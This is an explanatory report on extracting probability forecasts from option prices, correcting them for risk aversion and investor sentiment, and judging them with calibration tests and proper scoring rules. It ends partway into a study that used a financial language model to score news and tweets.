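# Separating investor sentiment from fundamental expectations in probabilistic financial forecasts

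## What option prices say about future market prices

A density forecast gives a probability for every possible outcome of an uncertain quantity, while a point forecast gives a single number. For example, a point forecast for a share index at the end of next month might be 10,200. A density forecast would also give the chance that the index ends below 9,000, above 11,000, or in any range between. Financial markets are an unusual source of density forecasts because investors trade options, which are contracts whose value depends on a future market price. An analyst can use the prices of many options on one index to infer a probability distribution for that index.

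However, the distribution reflects both how likely investors think each outcome is and how much they would dislike it, since people pay more for protection against a crash than the odds alone would justify. Investors may also have the odds wrong. Economists call this misjudgement "sentiment" and use "fundamental expectations" for the beliefs an unbiased investor would hold given the same information. Using option prices as a forecast requires separating sentiment from fundamental expectations. *Estimating real-world probabilities* (Crisóstomo, 2020), by an economist at Spain's securities regulator, tries to do this by correcting 15 option-based forecasts for sentiment and comparing them with the Spanish share index's later movements over about 21 years.

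### Who uses density forecasts

A bank that trades securities has to know how much it could lose on a bad day, which is a point in the lower tail of a density forecast. Since 1 January 2013, US regulators have required banks to report where in the forecast distribution each day's profit or loss fell, called the PIT value. Gordy and McNeil (2017), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, examined ten confidential samples of these reports. Some portfolios had too few outcomes in the tails and some too many, while others came close to the even spread expected from a well-calibrated forecast, one whose probabilities match observed frequencies.

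Central banks publish density forecasts as fan charts, in which bands of probability widen around a central path for inflation or growth. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), found that almost 75% of 25 central banks used them in 2025. The Bank of England introduced the format in 1993. A 2024 review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended that the Bank eliminate the charts because of their "weak conceptual foundations", and the Bank accepted all twelve of the review's recommendations, according to the news service MNI in *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*.

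Other official forecasts come straight from option prices. The Minneapolis Fed's *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* includes the probability of a 20% rise in the S&P 500 over the coming year, and the Atlanta Fed updates a distribution for short-term US interest rates every day. Staff of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, use options on the EURO STOXX 50 index to judge how far euro area shares might fall. *Navigating tail risks* (Andersen, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes their method and results.

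### From option prices to probabilities

A call option gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date. If the asset ends above the strike, the call pays the difference; otherwise it pays nothing. A put option gives the right to sell at the strike, so it pays when the asset ends below it. Exchanges list options with many strikes for the same date, which makes it possible to recover a distribution of the asset's price on that date. The price of a single call combines all the outcomes above its strike. Two calls with neighbouring strikes differ only in what they pay when the asset ends above the lower strike, so comparing their prices begins to separate one outcome from the next.

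Take an index that stands at 100 and can end at only 90, 100 or 110, with an interest rate of zero. Four calls trade at these prices:

| Strike | Price today | Pays if index ends at 90 | Pays if 100 | Pays if 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an investor buys one call with a strike of 90, sells two with a strike of 100 and buys one with a strike of 110. The position costs 10 − 5 + 0 = 5. If the index ends at 100, the position pays 10. If it ends at 90, every call expires worthless, and if it ends at 110, the 20 received on the first call covers the 20 owed on the two sold. A tenth of this position therefore costs 0.50 and pays 1 if the index ends at 100 and nothing if it ends at 90 or 110.

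The same recipe, which traders call a butterfly spread, works for the other two outcomes. Centred on 90, it costs 20 − 20 + 2.5 = 2.5 and pays 10, so the ticket for 90 costs 0.25. Centred on 110, it needs a call with a strike of 120, which is worth nothing because the index cannot get that high. The spread therefore costs 2.5 − 0 + 0 = 2.5, and the ticket for 110 also costs 0.25. The three ticket prices must add up to 1, because someone who buys all three receives 1 whatever happens, and at a zero interest rate a certain 1 costs 1 today. If the set cost less, anyone could buy it and make a riskless profit. Because the prices are positive and add up to 1, they behave like probabilities, and the risk-neutral probabilities in this example are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25.

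Douglas Breeden and Robert Litzenberger showed in 1978 that the recipe carries over to a market with a continuous range of outcomes. As the strikes move closer together, the butterfly spread turns into a second derivative. If $C(K)$ is the price of a call with strike $K$, $r$ the interest rate and $\tau$ the time to expiry, the risk-neutral density at $K$ is

$$f^{Q}(K) = e^{r\tau}\,\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial K^2}.$$

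The factor $e^{r\tau}$ undoes discounting, since buyers pay today for money they receive later. The first derivative also gives the risk-neutral probability that the asset ends at or below $K$, which is $1 + e^{r\tau}\,\partial C/\partial K$. These calculations don't require a theory of how the index moves, but they do require a smooth curve of call prices, and exchanges provide only scattered points. Andersen and colleagues fill the gaps by fitting a curve through the volatilities that the quoted prices imply. They turn the curve back into call prices on a fine grid of strikes, differentiate twice, set any negative densities to zero and rescale the density to integrate to one.

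With too few strikes, option prices don't determine a unique set of risk-neutral probabilities. *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (De Vries, 2026) gives the example of a stock that can end at 10, 11, 12 or 13, in a market with only a riskless asset, the stock and a call with a strike of 12. If the interest rate is zero, the stock costs 11.50 and the call costs 0.25, then probabilities of 0.25 for each outcome fit the prices, but so do 0.30, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.25. The price of a second call, with a strike of 11, would determine the probabilities, because that call would be worth 0.75 under the first set and 0.80 under the second.

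Real markets have the same gap in their tails, beyond the last quoted strike. Shikhman, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Learning of Latent Risk-Neutral Densities from Irregular Option Quotes*, constructed two densities that place about 3% of the probability differently below the lowest strike but give the same price for every option above it. When Breeden returned to the method in *Stock Market Insurance Prices, BL Skew, Conditional Marginal Utilities* (2024), he used only strikes between 80% and 120% of the current index, because Litzenberger had seen at Goldman Sachs in the late 1990s that extrapolations into the tails often missed actual market prices badly. The option-implied probability of a catastrophic fall may therefore depend largely on the analyst's choice of curve, whereas that of a moderate fall is based on traded prices.

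### Prices, not frequencies

In the three-outcome example, 0.25 is what investors pay today for a ticket that pays 1 if the index ends at 90. The example did not depend on how often the index has ended there or how often it will. Such tickets are called Arrow securities, after Kenneth Arrow, the economist who introduced them into theory, and their cost is called a state price. Chen and Kay (2026) write in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* that risk-neutral probabilities are state prices scaled up by the riskless return, and need not match any empirical frequency.

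Risk-neutral probabilities would match the true ones if investors judged the odds correctly and did not mind risk, hence the name. But people who own shares lose money in a crash just when their jobs and other savings are also under threat, so they will pay extra for a contract that pays out then, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the expected loss. In the example, the index ends at 100 on average under the risk-neutral probabilities. That is a return of zero, equal to the interest rate, because risk-neutral probabilities always give every asset the riskless return on average. If investors demand a reward for holding shares, the true probabilities must imply a higher average return.

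The gap can be very large. Breeden tracked the price of a claim that pays \$1 if the S&P 500 falls steeply over the following year. In March 2020, as the pandemic reached the United States, the price rose to 63.2 cents, the highest in data going back to the mid-2000s. Interpreted as a probability, that price would mean a steep further fall was more likely than not, but it may instead mean that investors had come to place a very high value on a dollar in that scenario.

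Whether to remove the insurance element from option-implied probabilities depends on their use. The Minneapolis Fed's *Market-Based Probabilities* recommends risk-neutral probabilities to policymakers because they include the value that households place on resources in good and bad times, which policymakers should consider when weighing costs against benefits. A forecaster wants to know how often something will happen, and so needs to remove the insurance element.

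### The pricing kernel and three densities

The pricing kernel, also called the stochastic discount factor, connects prices with probabilities. For each future state, it is the price of a euro delivered in that state divided by the state's probability. If a ticket that pays one euro when the market price ends at 90 costs 0.25 euros, and the true probability of that outcome is 0.20, the kernel in that state is 1.25. Investors therefore pay 25% more than the ticket's expected payoff. The price of any payoff is the probability-weighted average of the payoff times the kernel across all states.

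In the traditional theory, the kernel contains a discount for time and the marginal utility of wealth, $u'(x)$, which is the value to an investor of one more euro when the index ends at $x$. Marginal utility falls as people grow richer, so a traditional kernel slopes downwards from bad outcomes to good ones. Crisóstomo, drawing on earlier work in behavioural finance, adds a third component, the sentiment function $\Psi(x)$, which is the probability investors assign to each outcome divided by its real-world probability. It is above 1 for bad outcomes that investors think are more likely than they really are.

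This gives three densities for the same future price. The risk-neutral density $f^{Q}$ comes directly from option prices. Dividing it by marginal utility, and rescaling so that it still integrates to one, removes risk aversion and leaves the risk-adjusted density, which represents what investors believe, errors included. Dividing again by the sentiment function gives the real-world density $f^{RW}$, the distribution that outcomes actually follow, or a forecast that aims at it. Written as a single chain,

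$$f^{Q}(x)\;\propto\;u'(x)\,\Psi(x)\,f^{RW}(x),$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means "equal up to a constant".

Suppose that in the three-outcome market investors are moderately averse to risk and also too gloomy. The numbers might be these:

| Index ends at | Risk-neutral probability | Marginal utility | Risk-adjusted probability | Sentiment function | Real-world probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
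| 90 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

In the first row, investors put the probability of a fall to 90 at 0.20, twice the true 0.10. They value a euro in that state at 1.25, so they pay 0.25 for the ticket. The average outcome is 100 under the risk-neutral probabilities, 101 under investors' beliefs and 103 under the real-world probabilities. A forecaster who corrected only for risk aversion would recover a third of the expected gain.

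Option prices supply only the first column of probabilities. A second economist could explain the same prices without sentiment, by supposing that investors believe the true probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40 and value a euro at 2.50, 1.00 and 0.625 in the three states. No option trade could show which explanation was right.

Breeden's own interpretations show how much room option prices leave for different explanations. He measures the price of a dollar received after a steep market fall minus the price of a dollar received after a steep rise. When that difference jumped from 1.2 to 44.0 cents between December 2019 and 16 March 2020, he attributed it to higher risk aversion. When it turned negative in June 2024, at −9.9 cents, he wrote that the market seemed "a bit giddy", which is closer to explaining it by sentiment. Both interpretations are plausible, but the prices alone give no reason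 to explain the second case differently from the first.

Many papers correct risk-neutral densities only for risk aversion and call the results real-world densities, which can be misleading. *Option-based Equity Risk Premiums* (2019) does this, assuming a fixed degree of risk aversion, and finds that the risk-neutral densities put more weight on losses than the corrected ones, as theory predicts. In this report, the corrected densities are called risk-adjusted because they still contain any error in investors' beliefs.

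### Forecasts from past returns

The older way to build a density forecast uses the distribution of past returns on the index instead of option prices. The forecaster may give recent returns more weight or fit a statistical model to them. Past returns are real outcomes, so they include neither an insurance premium nor investors' pessimism, but they also don't include current prices. If a government announces new tariffs, option prices can move within minutes, while a histogram of thirty years of returns stays the same.

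Andersen and colleagues estimated the 10th percentile of the one-year return on the EURO STOXX 50, the return that the index has a one-in-ten chance of falling short of. The percentile implied by option prices was −17.2% at the end of September 2024, −23.7% on 9 April 2025, a week after the US tariff announcement, and −18.5% by 10 November. The historical percentile, based on returns since 1987, was fixed at −19.5%. Andersen and colleagues took the November figure as a sign that investors were underestimating the risk of a sharp fall. Unlike the historical percentile, the option-implied one includes a risk premium. Removing the premium would normally raise the November figure further above the historical one, which would strengthen their point. The April fall is harder to interpret, because higher odds of a crash, greater aversion to one and panic would all have lowered the percentile.

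Forecasts based on past data also become distorted after a shock enters the data. The BIS ran a standard economic model on the G7 countries and found that the model's fan chart for GDP growth became much wider when it included pandemic observations, because the width depends on past errors.

Option-implied densities have outperformed historical ones in studies comparing the two. Crisóstomo cites several surveys that reach this conclusion, along with an earlier comparison, Crisóstomo and Couso's *Financial density forecasts* (2018). Crisóstomo also reports that option-implied densities are more informative even when they are risk-neutral and not corrected for risk aversion.

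## How a probabilistic forecast is judged

An analyst can judge a point forecast by how far it was from the outcome. A density forecast is harder to judge, because it gives probabilities for many outcomes and only one happens. If a forecast puts the chance of a fall of 12% or more next month at 2%, and the index then falls by 13%, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been right and an unlikely fall happened. Evaluators therefore look at many forecasts together. *Financial density forecasts* uses 254 non-overlapping monthly forecasts of the Spanish index, and Crisóstomo uses the same 254 months to study sentiment.

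### Calibration and sharpness

If a forecast of the index is calibrated, then over many months the index should end below the forecast's 10th percentile about 10% of the time, below its median half the time, and so on. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast is, which evaluators often measure by the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles. Sharpness does not depend on the outcome, so a forecast that the index will end at exactly 10,200 is as sharp as possible even if it is wrong.

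A calibrated forecast can be useless. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a random number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Here μ stood for everything anyone could know about the current situation. An ideal forecaster knew μ and gave the exact distribution of the outcome. A "climatological" forecaster, named after the practice of forecasting weather from historical records, ignored μ and always gave the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2.

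| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of the interval | Average log score (higher is better) | Average CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | −1.41 | 0.56 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | −1.75 | 0.78 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | −1.52 | 0.61 |

The climatological forecaster was calibrated, but its forecast never changed, so it could not show whether this month was riskier than the last. The histogram of thirty years of share returns described earlier has the same fault. In the table, the climatological forecaster ranks last on both the log score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which depend on sharpness as well as calibration.

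The remaining forecaster comes from an example the meteorologist Hamill published in 2001. A chief forecaster gives each task at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always half a unit too high, and another's are half a unit too low. The third student's are centred correctly but have a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is wrong, but the errors offset each other so well that calibration checks hardly detect them. Sentiment could have the same effect on option-implied forecasts. If investors were too gloomy in some months and too cheerful in others, the forecasts could appear calibrated over 21 years while being wrong in most individual months.

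Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Evaluators check calibration with statistical tests and use scores to measure calibration and sharpness together.

### Testing calibration with PIT values

Tests of calibration usually start from PIT values, the same figures that US banks report to their regulators. If $F_t$ is the forecast's cumulative distribution function for month $t$ and $x_t$ is the outcome, the PIT value is

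$$p_t = F_t(x_t).$$

An outcome at the forecast's 30th percentile has a probability integral transform (PIT) value of 0.30. If the forecasts match the distributions that outcomes follow, PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the forecast periods don't overlap, the values should also be independent, since otherwise last month's miss would help predict this month's. Diebold, Gunther and Tay made these two properties a standard check on financial forecasts in 1998.

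A histogram of PIT values can also suggest what is wrong with the forecasts. A hump in the middle means that they are too wide, because too few outcomes fall near the edges. A U shape usually means that they are too narrow, and a slope means that they are biased upwards or downwards. In *Financial density forecasts*, all the models fitted to only six months of past returns had too many outcomes in the lowest bar, so they underestimated the chance of large losses. One model with fat tails on both sides, fitted to five years of returns, had almost no outcomes in the highest bar.

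Histograms are a matter of judgement, and tests for an even spread between 0 and 1 are weak in small samples. In 2001 Berkowitz proposed converting each PIT value into the matching point of a standard normal distribution, $z_t = \Phi^{-1}(p_t)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution function. A PIT value of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the forecasts are right, the $z_t$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The test fits the model

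$$z_t - \mu = \rho\,(z_{t-1} - \mu) + \varepsilon_t$$

and compares its likelihood with that of a model in which $\mu = 0$, $\rho = 0$ and $\varepsilon_t$ has a variance of 1. Twice the difference in log-likelihood is the test statistic. With three restrictions, a value above about 7.8 rejects calibration at the 5% level.

The Berkowitz test checks the mean, the variance and the link between one month and the next, but not the rest of the distribution's shape, so it can pass forecasts with badly wrong tails. Its $\rho$ measures only whether high values tend to follow high ones, so it can still be zero when large misses in either direction come in clusters, as they do when a forecaster ignores changes in volatility.

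The Jarque–Bera (JB) test fills part of the gap. It combines the skewness $S$ and kurtosis $K$ of the $n$ transformed values, which measure their asymmetry and the weight of their tails:

$$JB = \frac{n}{6}\left(S^2 + \frac{(K-3)^2}{4}\right).$$

A normal distribution has $S = 0$ and $K = 3$. Because the test uses only $S$ and $K$, a forecast with the wrong mean or spread can pass it. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test finds the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution of the values and the expected one. It can detect any kind of departure from the expected distribution, but it is not very sensitive to errors in the tails, where both curves must approach 0 or 1, and it ignores the order of the months.

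Each of three forecasts in *Financial density forecasts* failed a different test and passed the other two. The table gives p-values, the chances of a result at least as bad if the forecasts were calibrated. A p-value below 5% counts as a failure.

| Forecast | Berkowitz | Jarque–Bera | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing-volatility model, six months of past returns | **2.8%** | 50.0% | 74.1% |
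| Lognormal distribution, five years of past returns | 70.8% | **0.1%** | 5.8% |
| Lognormal distribution, current option prices | 10.7% | 12.7% | **1.6%** |

The changing-volatility model had the right shape but was too narrow, and its transformed values had a variance of 1.28. The lognormal forecasts based on past returns had nearly the right mean and variance, but large falls happened more often than forecast. The lognormal forecasts based on option prices gave too much probability to losses, which a risk premium or investor pessimism would produce.

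JB results need particular care because skewness and kurtosis use third and fourth powers, so one extreme value can change them greatly. If one of 254 otherwise normal values were −5, the statistic would be about 30, against a threshold of about 6. Crisóstomo covers the same months as *Financial density forecasts* and reports almost identical KS results for two of the same option-based models. But Crisóstomo's JB p-values are much lower, at 0.1% rather than 12.7% for the lognormal model and 0.2% rather than 50% for the Bates model, which allows for sudden jumps in price. One extreme month may be responsible, and Crisóstomo traces another odd result for the Bates model to a single outcome in September 2001.

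### Scores and the incentive to be honest

A forecast can pass all of these tests and still be as uninformative as the climatological one. Scores solve this problem by giving each forecast a number based on the forecast and the outcome. The log score is the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to what happened:

$$\text{LogS}(f, x) = \log f(x).$$

A sharp forecast scores well if it is concentrated near the outcome and badly if it is concentrated elsewhere. The level of the score depends on the units, so only differences between forecasts' scores are meaningful. Crisóstomo's totals are around −1,800 because the densities are per index point.

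The log score uses only the density at the exact outcome. If a forecast gave most of its probability to values very near the outcome, but little to the outcome itself, it gets no credit. CRPS, which Matheson and Winkler introduced in 1976, uses the whole distribution:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(y) - \mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}\big)^2\,dy.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{y \ge x\}$ is 0 when $y$ is below the outcome $x$ and 1 from $x$ upwards, which is the cumulative distribution a forecaster would give if they knew the outcome in advance. CRPS is therefore the squared distance between that distribution and the forecast distribution. It has the same unit as the outcome, such as percentage points of return, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

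Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this for a score $S$ where higher is better. If a forecaster believes the distribution is $Q$, the score is proper when

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\,S(Q, X) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q\,S(P, X)$$

for every other forecast $P$, and strictly proper when the two sides are equal only if $P = Q$. The expected amount lost by reporting $P$ is a measure of the distance between the two distributions. For the log score it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for CRPS it is the integral of the squared difference between the two cumulative distributions.

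The three-outcome market in the previous section illustrates propriety. The table gives the average scores that the market's three sets of probabilities for 90, 100 and 110 would receive.

| Forecast | Expected log score | Expected CRPS (index points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real-world probabilities (0.10, 0.50, 0.40) | −0.943 | 3.30 |
| Investors' beliefs, or risk-adjusted probabilities (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | −0.989 | 3.50 |
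| Risk-neutral probabilities (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | −1.040 | 3.75 |

Removing risk aversion improves both scores, and removing the error in investors' beliefs improves them again. Nobody can compute these expected scores for a real market because the true probabilities are unknown. But the average score over many months approaches the expected score, so a long sample can show whether correcting for sentiment brought the forecasts closer to the true probabilities.

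An improper score can make a worse forecast appear better. One such score is the density at the outcome, without the logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery tried it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five runs of a weather model, with a spread equal to the spread of the runs times an adjustable factor. The typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread of the runs, so a good forecast needed a factor above 1. The average CRPS was best at a factor of 1.62 and the average log score at 2.41, but the average density was best at 0.05, which would present the pressure as almost certain.

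### What a wrong spread or mean costs

Suppose that monthly returns really follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation, or spread, of 5%. A forecaster uses a normal distribution with spread $s$ and a mean that is wrong by $\Delta$. The expected loss in log score each month, compared with the true distribution, is

$$\ln\frac{s}{5} + \frac{25 + \Delta^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the true spread is 5%, a forecast with the right mean but a spread of 4% has an expected loss in log score of −0.223 + 0.781 − 0.5 = 0.058. With the right spread and a mean that is 1 percentage point too high, the loss is 1/50 = 0.02. The table also gives the loss for a spread that is one point too wide, and the losses in CRPS for all three errors. A forecaster who knew the true distribution would have an average CRPS of 2.82 percentage points.

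| Forecast error | Log points lost per month | Log points lost over 254 months | Increase in average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 4% instead of 5% | 0.058 | 14.8 | 0.031 |
| Spread of 6% instead of 5% | 0.030 | 7.5 | 0.026 |
| Mean 1 point too high | 0.020 | 5.1 | 0.056 |

Under the log score, the narrow forecast is much worse than the one with the wrong mean, but under CRPS it is better. The scores disagree because the log score falls very steeply when an outcome is far out in the tail. In a month when the return is 20 points below its mean, a forecaster with a spread of 4% loses 4.3 log points to one with the true spread, more than 70 times the average monthly loss. Their CRPS values for that month differ by only 0.56 points, and both are above 17. Which score to prefer depends on the use of the forecast. A bank worried about ruin has reason to care about the steep penalty, but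 the ranking of two forecasts may then depend on one or two months.

In about one in eighteen samples of 254 months, the forecaster whose mean is too high would still, by luck, get a better total log score than one who knew the true distribution.

The Berkowitz test statistic is twice the number of log points that the forecasts would have gained if they had been reshaped, with hindsight, using the best-fitting values of $\mu$, $\rho$ and the variance. A forecaster who loses 14.8 log points because the spread is too narrow can therefore expect a statistic of about 30, far above the threshold of 7.8. The KS test would often miss the same error, because the largest gap between the true and expected distributions of PIT values is 0.054, and with 254 forecasts the test rejects only if the observed gap exceeds about 0.085.

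This relationship helps to explain why a forecast can score well and still fail calibration tests. In *Financial density forecasts*, the density taken directly from option prices through the Breeden–Litzenberger formula had the third-best log score of 15 models, 27.7 points above a simple historical benchmark, but failed the Berkowitz test with a statistic of 15.3. Reshaping the density would have added half that statistic, or 7.6 log points, and put it ahead of the leading model's 31.3. That gain is calculated with hindsight and would be smaller in practice, but it suggests that the forecast contained useful information in a distorted form. Reshaping can correct the distortion, but it can't add information that a forecast lacks.

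### A square root in the CRPS formula

The formulas for the average CRPS in Crisóstomo's preprint and in *Financial density forecasts* take the square root of each month's integral. This makes the score improper, even though the root does not change the ranking of the months from best to worst.

A yes-or-no event shows why. Suppose the event has a probability of 0.3, and a forecaster reports a probability $p$. If outcomes count as 1 for yes and 0 for no, CRPS is $(1-p)^2$ when the event happens and $p^2$ when it doesn't. The expected score is

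$$0.3\,(1-p)^2 + 0.7\,p^2,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.3$, so honesty pays. With the square root, the expected score becomes

$$0.3\,(1-p) + 0.7\,p = 0.3 + 0.4\,p,$$

which is lowest at $p = 0$. An honest forecaster would average 0.42, while one who always said that the event was impossible would average 0.30. For any event with a probability above one half, the best report would be 1.

The effect is smaller for a continuous outcome but goes in the same direction. If returns are normal with a true spread of 5%, a forecaster who reports normal distributions gets the best average root score by claiming a spread of about 3.8%. Using such a score in a study of sentiment would be a serious problem because it would favour overconfident forecasts, and overconfidence is one of the errors that Crisóstomo tries to correct.

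However, the reported results fit CRPS without the square root. Crisóstomo reports averages between 3.41% and 3.58% for the forecasts without a sentiment correction. For a calibrated normal forecast, CRPS without the root averages 0.564 times the spread. The Spanish index moved by less than 4% in 59 of the 120 months from 2007 to 2016, which implies a monthly spread of about 6% and a CRPS of about 3.4%. With the root, the average would be about 1.8 for returns in percent or 0.18 for returns in decimals. The preprint also interprets a CRPS of 0.03 as an average deviation of 3%, which makes sense only without the root. The error is therefore probably in the printed formula, not the calculations.

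### Monitoring calibration as outcomes arrive

The tests described so far assume the evaluator chose the sample size in advance. But a bank or central bank receives a new outcome every month and wants to know as soon as its forecasts go wrong. If it runs a KS test every month and stops at the first p-value below 5%, the chance of a false alarm is much higher than 5%. Full-sample tests can also miss errors that cancel over time, like those of Hamill's forecaster.

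Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, address both problems with a method that Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel published in 2023. It works like a series of bets against the forecaster. The evaluator starts with a capital of 1 and, each month, bets that the next PIT value will follow the pattern of past ones instead of an even spread. The pattern is a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 that can be humped, U-shaped or sloping. With parameters $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ fitted to the earlier PIT values, the new value $p$ multiplies the capital by

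$$E = \frac{p^{\hat\alpha - 1}(1-p)^{\hat\beta - 1}}{B(\hat\alpha, \hat\beta)},$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which makes the density integrate to one. If past forecasts were too narrow, the fitted curve might be U-shaped, with both parameters equal to 0.5. A PIT value of 0.02 would then multiply the capital by 2.3, and a value of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.64 of its previous size.

If the forecasts are calibrated, no such strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The evaluator can therefore check the capital every month and stop at any time. Statisticians call the monthly multiplier an e-value. Its logarithm is the number of log points by which a forecast reshaped according to past errors would have beaten the original that month. The Berkowitz statistic measures a similar gain, but it reshapes the forecast with hindsight instead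 of using only what the evaluator knew at the time.

Grob and colleagues built monthly inflation forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, and compared the e-values with KS tests on the full samples. One model summarises about 20 economic series in a few common factors. Its one-month US forecasts, evaluated from 1986 to 2025, had a KS p-value of 0.97, which would normally be taken as excellent calibration. But the capital reached about 10,000 in the 1990s, when the forecasts were too wide. The forecasts were then too narrow in the early 2000s, so the errors largely cancelled in the full sample. For the euro area, the same model had a KS p-value of 0.815. The capital stayed near 1 until late 2022, then rose to about 10 million because the forecasts were too narrow for post-pandemic inflation.

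A fall in capital doesn't show that the forecasts have improved, because the bets only win when the error resembles earlier ones. In the US example, the capital fell in the early 2000s even though the forecasts were still miscalibrated, because the evaluator was still betting that they were too wide. The KS test also sometimes detected miscalibration that the e-values did not detect. For one machine-learning model of euro area inflation, it rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.004, while the capital rose to 100 early on and then spent most of the period below 1.

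Forecasts that look further ahead are harder to monitor because their periods overlap and their errors are related. For a 12-month horizon, Grob and colleagues split the forecasts into 12 separate series, bet on each and average the results. The euro area has at most 175 forecasts, so each series has at most 15, and the evaluator places no bets on the first ten while learning the pattern. Rejecting calibration at the 1% level also takes stronger evidence, because the average of the highest capital reached in each series must exceed about 675 instead of 100. The one-month forecasts of the Spanish index don't overlap, so an evaluator could use the simpler version on them.

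## Investor sentiment as an error in beliefs

A calibration test can show that a forecast from option prices is wrong, but not why. One possible cause is sentiment, the gap between investors' beliefs and the real-world density. The sentiment function $\Psi(x)$ is the probability that investors give an outcome $x$ divided by its real-world probability. If it is 1 for every outcome, there is no sentiment, even if investors are worried.

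Crisóstomo divides sentiment into three errors. Optimism is an error in the expected return, overconfidence is an error in the spread of returns, and tail sentiment is an error in the probability of extreme returns. *Sentiment, Risk Aversion, and Time Preference* (Barone-Adesi, Mancini and Shefrin, 2015) defines optimism as the return investors expect minus the true expected return, and overconfidence as the true standard deviation of returns minus the one investors expect. Negative values mean pessimism and underconfidence. The word "overconfidence" comes from the idea that people who trust their own information too much underestimate how far returns could differ from what they expect.

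The table shows the sentiment function for one example of each error, assuming monthly returns really follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a spread of 5%.

| Investors' error | Return of −10% | Return of 0% | Return of +10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism: they expect a mean of 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 | 1.46 |
| Overconfidence: they expect a spread of 4% | 0.41 | 1.25 | 0.41 |
| Fear of a crash: they give the worst 5% of outcomes a probability of 8%, and the best 5% a probability of 2% | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

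Investors can make several of these errors at once. Crisóstomo multiplies the corresponding functions, so the errors can reinforce or offset each other. For investors who are both overconfident and afraid of a crash, the product before rescaling is about 0.41 × 1.60 = 0.66 for a 10% fall and 0.41 × 0.40 = 0.16 for a 10% rise. They would underestimate the probability of both moves, but much less for the fall.

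### Risk aversion, bad news and mood

Someone who buys crash insurance because a crash would be painful correctly expects to lose money on it most of the time. A pessimist buys the same insurance because they overestimate how often crashes happen. Both push up its price, so a forecaster's estimate of sentiment depends on how much of the price they have already attributed to risk aversion.

Suppose investors have power utility, in which the coefficient γ measures how much they dislike low-wealth states, and monthly log returns have a standard deviation of 5%. Each unit of γ then raises the mean of the risk-adjusted density by the variance of returns, or 0.25 percentage points a month. A forecaster who assumes that γ is 2 when it is really 4 leaves 0.5 points of risk premium in the density. This would look like pessimism half as large as the optimism in the table, even if investors had judged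 the probabilities correctly.

Bad news can also make forecasts gloomier without causing any error in beliefs. In the three-outcome market described earlier, investors gave a fall to 90 a probability of 0.20 when the true probability was 0.10, so the sentiment function was 2. If a banking crisis then raised the true probability to 0.30 and investors also put it at 0.30, they would be gloomier but would have no sentiment about that outcome. Sentiment is a departure from what an unbiased investor would believe given the same information, not from the long-run average.

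In everyday use, "sentiment" often means mood, which analysts measure with surveys, the tone of news articles or indicators of market activity. The general measure academic researchers use most is the Baker–Wurgler index. In 2006, Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler started with six signs of investor enthusiasm, including the number of companies going public and how much their shares rose on the first day of trading. They removed the part of each that economic conditions could explain and extracted a common factor from what remained.

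A high value of the index suggests that investors are enthusiastic, but it doesn't show which probabilities they misjudge or by how much. Barone-Adesi and colleagues found that the index strongly reflects optimism but not overconfidence or fears of a crash. Crisóstomo uses measures based on market activity instead of surveys or social media, partly because algorithms do a growing share of trading and seldom appear in either.

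### Mood as a useful predictor

Measures of mood can improve a forecast even if investors have made no mistake. In *Forecasting U.S. equity market volatility with attention and sentiment to the economy*, Halousková and Lyócsa (2025) tried to predict the next day's price variation for 404 large US stocks. They collected more than two million tweets and 6,660 articles from the *Financial Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* about the stock market in general and ten regular economic announcements, such as interest rate decisions and inflation figures. They used FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, to score how positive and how negative each item was.

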